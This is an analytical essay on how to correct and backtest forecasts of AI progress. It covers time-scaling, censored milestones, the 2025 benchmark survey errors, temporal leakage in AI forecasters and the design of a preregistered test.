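The shift and the scaling give the same median but different dates elsewhere in the forecast. Moving every date two years earlier hardly affects the distant ones, and it would put anything forecast for the next two years in the past. Neither method changes the chance of "never", but both can change the chance of "not before 2100", because an event forecast for 2110 may move into this century.

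A shift makes sense if the forecaster's information is out of date by a fixed amount. Scaling makes sense if the forecaster misjudges the pace, since progress 1.5 times as fast as expected cuts every wait to two thirds of its forecast length. Remapping doesn't depend on a particular cause, but it needs many more outcomes, including some from the late part of the distribution.

Forecasters often use time-scaling informally. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress is running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which amounts to multiplying the scenario's waits by 1.1 to 1.4. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) suggests that developments AI company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18. Both factors push forecast dates later, although Todd's main finding is that nearly everyone else expected slower progress than occurred.

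### Why early arrivals mislead

Suppose a forecaster predicts ten milestones and gives each an exponential waiting time with a mean of 5 years, so the chance of arrival in the next month stays the same however long the wait has lasted. After 3 years, four milestones have arrived, at 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5 years. They took 1.5 years on average, so the forecast waits appear more than three times too long.

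But that average could include only milestones that arrived within 3 years. Even if the forecasts had been exactly right, such early arrivals would have averaged about 1.35 years. Statisticians call the other six milestones *censored*, because we know only that they take more than 3 years.

To use all ten, let m be the true mean. An arrival after t years contributes (1/m)e^(−t/m) to the likelihood of the record, and a milestone still outstanding after 3 years contributes e^(−3/m). Multiplying the ten terms gives

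m^(−4) × e^(−24/m),

where 24 is the total number of years waited: 6 for the four arrivals and 18 for the six others. This is largest when m is 24/4, or 6 years. The forecast mean was 5, so there is no sign that the forecasts were too late.

There is also no proof that they were right, because with only four arrivals, a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 2.3 to 22 years. But correcting by the arrivals alone would clearly be a mistake. It would raise the forecast chance that a new milestone arrives within 3 years from 45% to 86%, although only 40% of the last ten arrived that soon.

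A similar check works for distributions of any shape. It adds up −ln(1 − p) across all milestones, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the milestone arriving by the date it did, or by today if it hasn't arrived. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the total should on average equal the number of arrivals. Here the total is 24/5, or 4.8, compared with 4 actual arrivals.

Censoring also limits percentile remapping. After 3 years, the record shows that 40% of milestones arrived by the forecaster's 45th-percentile date. It has no data on later percentiles, so remapping can't correct the tail of the forecast or the chance of "never".

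All this assumes that someone would notice when a milestone is reached. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR's tasks are now too easy for the newest models, so AI may pass that mark without any official record. Counting the milestone as not yet reached would then make progress look slower than it was.

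### Olympiad gold and a Millennium Prize

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold that month. If percentiles were remapped based on this one result, the superforecasters' new median for a milestone would be a date by which they had thought it very unlikely to happen.

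How surprising the result is depends on what else the same people were forecasting. If it was one of a dozen independent milestones, each with the same chance of arriving by then, at least one would arrive that early 24% of the time if the superforecasters' figure was right and 66% of the time if the experts' was. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A fair record has to include the time that has already passed without milestones like this one arriving.

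A bigger surprise came from the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In 2025 the expert panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one by 2040. That had happened by November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified it. It arguably happened two months earlier. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a solution by people and AI to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The solution covers only the case in which an external force acts on the fluid.

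The 60% figure is one point on a distribution. A constant yearly chance of about 6% would put the median date around the end of 2036 and the chance of arrival by November 2026 at about 7%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave 81% by 2040 and another quarter only 30%. Even 81% implies only about a 12% chance by November 2026. The experts' actual probabilities for that date may have been lower, since Todd, who expected faster progress in mathematics than most panelists, gave just 7% by December 2027.

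Assuming a constant chance each year, the forecast's median wait was about 11 years, but the actual wait was little more than one. This suggests multiplying forecast waits by about a tenth. However, even a well-calibrated forecaster will see an event arrive by the 7th percentile of their forecast about once in 14 times, so this miss is weak evidence for such a large correction. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. That forecast missed for the same reason as the panel's, and probably for much the same reason as the Olympiad forecasts, so these other mathematics forecasts add little evidence.

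### Are AI models' date forecasts too late as well?

Correcting a frozen AI model's forecasts would avoid some of the problems of correcting people's. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave six models descriptions of scientific advances made after the models' training data ended, and asked when each advance would become public. All six tended to give dates that were too late, which Wu and colleagues call *temporal conservatism*.

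| Model | Training data ends | Average error (months late) | Median error (months late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 12.6 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 15.7 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 25.6 | 12 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 4.9 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 35.9 | 26 |

These errors can't be used directly as corrections, because the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026. A model's forecast of 2028 could be marked too late but never too early, since the test left out advances that will take until 2028. In the ten-milestone example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the median time of about 3.5 years would appear more than two years late on the milestones that arrived early.

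Selection can't explain the differences between models tested on the same advances. The training data for LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o both end before the test period, yet the models' average errors differ by 31 months. If AI models have a bias, each model needs its own correction.

Wu and colleagues also found that always guessing the average date of the advances beat every model by a wide margin. But a forecaster couldn't have known that average beforehand, and it will always be close when all the advances fall within a short period. In a smaller test on 100 AI advances, people predicted dates better than GPT-4o did with the same evidence. But they answered after many of the advances had become public, and may have remembered some despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

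A fairer question was when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would rise from 79.6% in April 2026 to 83%. The answer was unknown when the models replied, so the score could also have risen later than they predicted. It reached 83% in May, earlier than any model had predicted. But this is one question from a larger set, and the first to resolve will naturally be those where progress was quick.

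### Moving medians in researcher surveys

Nobody has a record of resolved AGI forecasts from which to estimate a correction, so some people look instead at how forecasts have moved. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as surveys in 2016 and 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved from 2060 to 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and from 2164 to 2116 for the full automation of labour.

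One forecast date moved 13 years earlier and the other moved 48 years earlier, but the remaining time fell by similar proportions, from 38 to 24 years (37%) and from 142 to 93 years (35%). The researchers revised their forecasts almost as if they had multiplied both waits by the same factor. This favours time-scaling over a date shift, at least as a description of how people change their minds.

However, a revision shows only that the researchers disagreed with their predecessors, not which group was closer to the truth, so it can't be counted as an error. The groups also differed, because the 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues instead of two and had about four times as many participants.

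The medians also depend on how analysts process the responses. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplied only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each response and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. A correction to the far tail may therefore correct the analyst's choice of curve more than the respondents' beliefs.

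The wording of the question matters more than any of this. The two 2023 medians are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperforms people at every task sounds similar to one that could automate all labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the gap to framing.

It also describes a *moving horizon*, a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks, though the evidence comes from a limited set of predictions. Forecasters with this habit would keep moving their dates later, and their old forecasts would prove too early. The Metaculus crowd has instead moved its median earlier, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many others, which may partly explain the early date but not the size of the change.

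### How far the AGI date moves

The expert panel forecast AGI in spring 2026. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecast is for when most panelists will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after one first exists.

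The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050 for AGI, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Scaling the panel's median forecast by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Without the assumption, the median date is about 2057.

The table shows several corrections, with the remaining time measured from 2026 and the last 20% treated as "never". The three-year shift comes from Todd, who forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The factor of two thirds is based on progress being 50% faster than forecast, which is the upper end of Ajeya Cotra's estimate for her 2026 milestones. The tripled odds are only an illustration.

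| Correction | Median if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall median | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | 2057 | 80% |
| Shift 3 years earlier | 2047 | 2054 | 80% |
| Multiply the time by 2/3 | 2042 | 2047 | 80% |
| Multiply the time by 1/10, as for the Millennium problem | 2028 | 2029 | 80% |
| Triple the odds of arrival by each date | 2040 | 2042 | 92% |

The corrected median ranges from 2028 to 2047, and all of these corrections assume that forecasters' dates have been too late. The factor of a tenth is the hardest to defend because it comes from one event in the field where AI has advanced most unexpectedly. The three-year shift is doubtful because Todd was more than three years out on a forecast of about five years, and a proportionally similar error in a forecast of 2050 would be much larger. Cotra's factor has a better basis because she assessed all ten of her milestones,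 including those AI hadn't reached, but it covers only seven months of progress.

The choice of forecasters can matter as much as the choice of correction. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the AI Digest survey's respondents expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Their definition seems to have included physical work, which should make it harder to meet than the panel's.

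### From narrow milestones to broad ones

Cotra declined to make this kind of correction, writing in Planned Obsolescence that she didn't necessarily think she should "mechanically" raise her probabilities of much more extreme milestones just because earlier ones had come sooner than expected. One such milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human technical staff than its AI agents. Her main reason was that her ten tasks were easy to specify, and so easier for AI than most tasks.

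This is a strong reason when the hardest part of a milestone determines its date. Suppose AGI requires AI to do research mathematics, forecast to take 4 years, and the work of an events manager, forecast to take 24. If the mathematics takes only 2 years, the forecast for AGI is still 24 years. In Cotra's results, AI was far ahead of forecast in mathematics but not in logistics, which is consistent with this example. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

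The argument for carrying the errors over is that some narrow skills can speed up everything else. If AI that is good at mathematics and programming does more of the work of improving AI, the events manager's job may be automated sooner too, though how much sooner is very uncertain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used METR's time horizons to forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they concede that nobody knows what time horizon this would take, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers, which is closer to the milestone itself. With the new methods and evidence, their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

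In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Their short-term record therefore doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. The whole group could still share a bias, because a mistake that everyone makes on both short-term and long-term questions wouldn't produce a correlation between accuracy and risk estimates across participants.

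A forecaster who thinks that half of the error on narrow milestones, measured on a logarithmic scale, carries over to AGI would multiply the panel's remaining time by 0.82 instead of two thirds. The median would then move from 2050 to 2046, not 2042. The choice of one half is a guess about how AI progress works, and forecasters can't test it against AGI until AGI arrives or enough of the forecast time has passed without it.

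## Would correction rules have improved past AI forecasts?

Nobody can test a correction on AGI forecasts yet, but analysts can *backtest* one on shorter-range AI forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The few backtests possible so far don't show that correction would have helped.

### How to run a fair backtest

To test whether a correction rule would have improved forecasts made in January 2025, an analyst may estimate the rule only from questions that had resolved by then. The analyst must also fix its size, its scale and the questions it covers before looking at later outcomes. The analyst then re-estimates the rule for each new batch, as Webb and Croushore did with inflation forecasts.

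The analyst should compare the accuracy of the corrected forecasts with that of the raw forecasts, a rule that predicts no change, and a trend fitted to the data available at the time. If the trend is the most accurate, the analyst should use it instead of correcting the forecasts.

The fairest comparison pairs the raw and corrected forecasts for each question. The analyst subtracts the corrected forecast's absolute error from the raw forecast's, then averages these gains across questions. This keeps a few hard questions from hiding the rule's effect. Questions that share a cause, such as a single new model that sets several records, should count as one observation.

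It is hard to keep hindsight out of a test of correction rules on past forecasts. An analyst who tests the rule "raise benchmark forecasts" probably chose it because they remember the surprises of 2022, and they may already know how 2025 turned out.

### Four benchmarks from 2025

The AI Digest survey allows a small backtest. It covered four benchmarks scored in percent, and an analyst at the time could have learned a correction rule from Steinhardt's contest. The table shows the outcome minus the forecast, in percentage points. The last column averages the absolute errors.

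| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | OSWorld | FrontierMath | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | −7.1 | +20.0 | +12.6 | +0.7 | 10.1 |
| Add 5 points | −12.1 | +15.0 | +7.6 | −4.3 | 9.8 |
| Add 10 points | −17.1 | +10.0 | +2.6 | −9.3 | 9.8 |
| Add 15 points | −22.1 | +5.0 | −2.4 | −14.3 | 11.0 |
| Add 0.6 to the log odds | −12.1 | +7.2 | −0.6 | −14.1 | 8.5 |
| Add 1.2 to the log odds | −15.2 | −2.4 | −10.7 | −28.2 | 14.1 |
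| No change from the starting score | +25.9 | +47.0 | +48.1 | +38.7 | 39.9 |

Adding a fixed number of points hardly helps. Any amount from 0.7 to 12.6 points gives the same average miss, 9.75, because each extra point in that range improves two forecasts and worsens the other two by the same amount. Adding 15 points raises the SWE-bench forecast to an impossible 103%, and capping it at 100% lowers the average miss from 11.0 to 10.2. Small corrections look better under squared error, which penalises the large miss on Cybench more heavily. Adding 5 points reduces the root-mean-square error from 12.3 to 10.6.

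The analyst would also have had to choose the size of the correction without seeing this table, and whether it helped would have depended on which of the contest's benchmarks they included. On MATH and MMLU, the contest's forecasters had been too low by an average of about 24 points, or 1.2 in log odds. Either correction would have made the 2025 forecasts much worse, with an average miss of more than 14 points. The contest also had two less famous benchmarks, which the analyst might have forgotten. Forecasters underestimated one and overestimated the other. If those two errors roughly cancelled, the average underestimate across all four benchmarks was about 12 points, or 0.6 in log odds, and a correction of that size would have helped slightly.

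Even the best row in the table is weak evidence that a correction would have helped. Adding 0.6 to the log odds reduces the average miss by 1.6 points, but the standard error of that gain is about 6.5 points, even assuming the four questions are independent. The gain also disappears when the errors are measured in log odds, where the average miss is 0.54 with or without the correction.

A later change to the data matters more than the correction. Epoch AI first recorded an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later updated it to 72.6%. With the original figure, the survey missed by an average of 8.5 points, and adding 0.6 to the log odds would have raised the average miss to 10.1.

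The respondents' explanations suggest why one rule couldn't fix all four forecasts. According to Epoch AI, some expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to rise quickly to about 90%, as scores often do once models start to do well on a benchmark. Raising every forecast would correct the Cybench forecast, which was too low, but worsen the SWE-bench Verified forecast, which was already too high.

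The no-change rule did far worse than the survey, missing by about 40 points on average. The average miss falls to 30 if the rule starts from the scores OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was open.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a trend to predict January 2026 scores on two of the four benchmarks. Its forecasts of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench were both slightly closer to the outcome than the survey's. On RE-Bench, however, its forecast of 0.73 was further from the outcome of 1.13 than the survey's median of 1.1. Raising the trend's forecasts would have made them more accurate on Cybench and RE-Bench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

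### Doubling the revenue forecast

The survey's median forecast for AI companies' revenue was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Doubling the forecast would have given $32 billion, almost exactly right, but there were no comparable earlier forecasts from which to learn that rule. Anyone who proposes doubling because of this result has chosen the rule to fit the outcome.

The first proper test will be the revenue forecasts for the end of 2026, which have no final outcome yet. The 2025 result supports two rules. The raw error implies multiplying forecasts by 1.9. However, about half of that error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the survey's outdated starting figure. If the next survey supplies a current figure, only the error in forecast growth needs correcting, which implies multiplying by about 1.4. An analyst should choose between the two rules before seeing the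 outcome.

### Published backtests of capability trends

Researchers have backtested trends in AI capabilities more often than corrections to human forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues compared six trend methods on 38 language models, repeatedly fitting each method to earlier models and forecasting later ones. Some methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predict a measure of general ability and then convert it into a score. The tests all cover a short period, so they provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

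Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a longer record by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. In their model, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Because easy and hard benchmarks share the scale, the trend can continue after a benchmark reaches its ceiling. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

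Extending the trend from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Ho and colleagues chose this date as the least favourable, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month. Because the test uses only this starting date, it doesn't show how large the trend's errors usually are. How small the error looks also depends on the scale. By the researchers' conversion, 0.1 units of capability corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in time horizon.

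A correction probably would not have prevented this miss. The pace of improvement nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, so earlier errors contained no sign of the speedup. Epoch AI reports a similar speedup on its own index, where the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect such a change quickly. In simulations with moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so someone who raised their forecasts after every detection would often have been responding to a false alarm.

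### Changing tests and few sources

A backtest also needs outcomes that are comparable from year to year. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence up to August 2026 on 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. The audit covered a selection of systems, so its percentages describe only that sample.

One problem is that benchmarks change. METR replaced its set of time-horizon tasks in January 2026, and the audit compared seven models measured on both sets. On a logarithmic scale, differences between the models' time horizons were about 1.2 times as large on the new set (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A time horizon that doubled every seven months on the old tasks would therefore double about every 5.8 months on the new ones, even if the models were the same. A forecaster who had correctly extended the old trend would appear to have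 underestimated progress.

Seven models are too few to measure this effect well. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

The 2025 survey had similar problems. According to Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and the RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven original problems. The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's tests of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower scores. Part of each forecast error may therefore come from a change in the test.

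The audit's other main finding is that the evidence comes from few sources. METR's time-horizon project produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. Costa weighted the sources by how many results each supplied and found them equivalent to only 1.85 sources of equal size. A flaw in METR's tasks could therefore affect most of the record, and a correction fitted to that record would partly correct for the flaw.

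### Rerunning AI forecasters on old questions

An AI forecasting system could provide a much larger sample, because researchers can rerun it on old questions, much as weather services produce reforecasts.

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a set of 1,907 resolved questions. Each comes with tens of thousands of web pages saved before it resolved, and the forecaster can search only those pages. Running the full set once takes hours and costs about $2,000.

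The sample is large enough to detect small differences. Over 1,810 paired questions, FutureSearch's own system beat the best rival in its comparison by 0.010 on a score similar to the Brier score, with a margin of error of about 0.003. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions, so with only 40 questions it would be about 0.02, twice the difference between the systems. FutureSearch acknowledges that developers who keep adjusting a system on the same questions can overfit to them, so it uses live tournaments as its final test.

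Correcting an AI forecaster could be useful in its own right, because the best ones are now very accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

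An AI system's forecasts may not have the same bias as people's. Wu and colleagues tested six models, which all dated scientific advances too late, but by very different amounts. The models were also close to chance at judging whether an advance would happen by a given date, and did worse than if they had always answered "no".

Most of the questions aren't about AI, either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) break down 6,402 ForecastBench questions by topic, and only 259 concern science and technology. Thousands of resolved questions about wars and share prices can show whether a system is generally overconfident, but not whether it underestimates AI progress.

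### When the system already knows the answer

The main danger in rerunning old questions is *leakage*, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. The system's training data may describe the event, or a search limited to old pages may return one that someone has since updated.

Leakage makes a bias look smaller than it is. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a mixture,

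leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and w is the share of the answer that the system has absorbed. The forecast's error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, and its squared error by (1 − w)². If w is one half, the squared error falls by 75%, so the system looks far more accurate than it is.

Suppose a system would give 10% to AI milestones if it didn't know their outcomes, and 45% of them arrive. With w at one half, its average forecast in the backtest is 27.5%, so the measured bias is 17.5 percentage points instead of 35. An analyst who used that figure to correct new forecasts would raise them by only half as much as needed.

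Telling a model to ignore what it knows isn't enough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to answer questions from 2023–2025 using only what was known before 2023. The instruction closed only about half of the accuracy gap between questions that resolved before the models' training data ended and those that resolved afterwards. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

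Some of that gap may come from fresher background knowledge rather than leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably for this reason. Comparing a model's scores before and after its training data ends can't separate the two effects. Li and colleagues partly address the problem by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. The model whose training data covered that period had a Brier score of 0.136, against 0.204 for the other, though the two had scored about equally on questions that neither could have seen.

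To measure leakage directly, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that one copy's documents left out the outcomes. A single document stating the answer improved the average Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 such documents improved it by 0.063. In commercial models, they found a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5 but no significant leakage in the others. Most of these tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, so undetected leakage could be several times as large as the 0.010 lead that FutureSearch measured.

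The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that if a question about whether something will happen before 2036 has already resolved, the answer must be "yes". They found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. Questions about whether AI will reach a milestone by a distant deadline are especially prone to it.

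The cleanest approach uses only questions that resolve after the system's training ended, with a few months' margin because developers' stated cutoff dates are unreliable. This shrinks the sample again. *FutureSim* (2026) has 330 such questions, but all resolved within a three-month period in early 2026, so many probably depend on the same events. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with a different starting date.

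### How many results would separate a useful rule from luck?

If a rule adds c to every forecast, the squared error on a question with original error e falls by 2ce − c². With a true bias of b and a spread of σ, the average gain is 2cb − c², and the gains have a standard deviation of 2cσ. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% level, the expected gain must be about 2.8 times its standard error. That takes

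n = (5.6σ / (2b − c))²

independent questions.

The four benchmark errors from 2025 had a spread of about 0.7 in log odds. The table uses that figure and assumes the analyst chose the correction in advance and knew the true bias.

| True bias (log odds) | Questions needed, full correction | Questions needed, half correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, about the 2025 average | 171 | 76 |
| 0.6 | 43 | 19 |
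| 1.2, the average for MATH and MMLU in 2022 | 11 | 5 |

A half correction improves forecasts less than a full one, but it takes fewer questions to show that it helps, because its effect varies much less from question to question. The smallest question counts are rough because the formula relies on an approximation that works poorly in tiny samples.

A bias as large as the one on MATH and MMLU would show up quickly, but one the size of the 2025 average would take years to detect. Ten benchmark questions a year with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, so collecting the equivalent of 76 independent questions would take about 42 years. With a correlation of 0.1, it would take about 14. Asking about more varied subjects would help more than adding another coding benchmark, if the same correction makes sense for all the subjects.

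### A preregistered test

An analyst can keep hindsight from influencing a correction rule by publishing the rule and the scoring method before the outcomes are known. For benchmark forecasts, the rule might add half of the average past error in log odds, giving each earlier year equal weight. It would not adjust forecasts of public opinion and other subjects, because their errors have run in different directions.

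The plan should list every question to be scored and specify which version of each benchmark counts, who measures the score and on what date. It should also cover what happens if a benchmark changes or scores reach the ceiling. Otherwise, the analyst could drop a question after seeing an unwelcome result. The analyst should save the raw forecasts, the no-change forecasts and a trend with fixed starting data at the same time.

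The main result would be the average reduction in squared error for each year, with each year counted as one observation. If the rule made no difference and years were independent, it would have an even chance of appearing to help in any one year, so a single good year would be very weak evidence, however many questions it included. The rule would appear to help in four years out of four by luck about 6% of the time, and in five out of five about 3%.

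AI Digest's survey for 2026 can no longer provide a clean test of a correction rule, because most of that year's results were public by December. Forecasts for 2027 could provide the first clean test if someone publishes a rule before that year's results start to come out.
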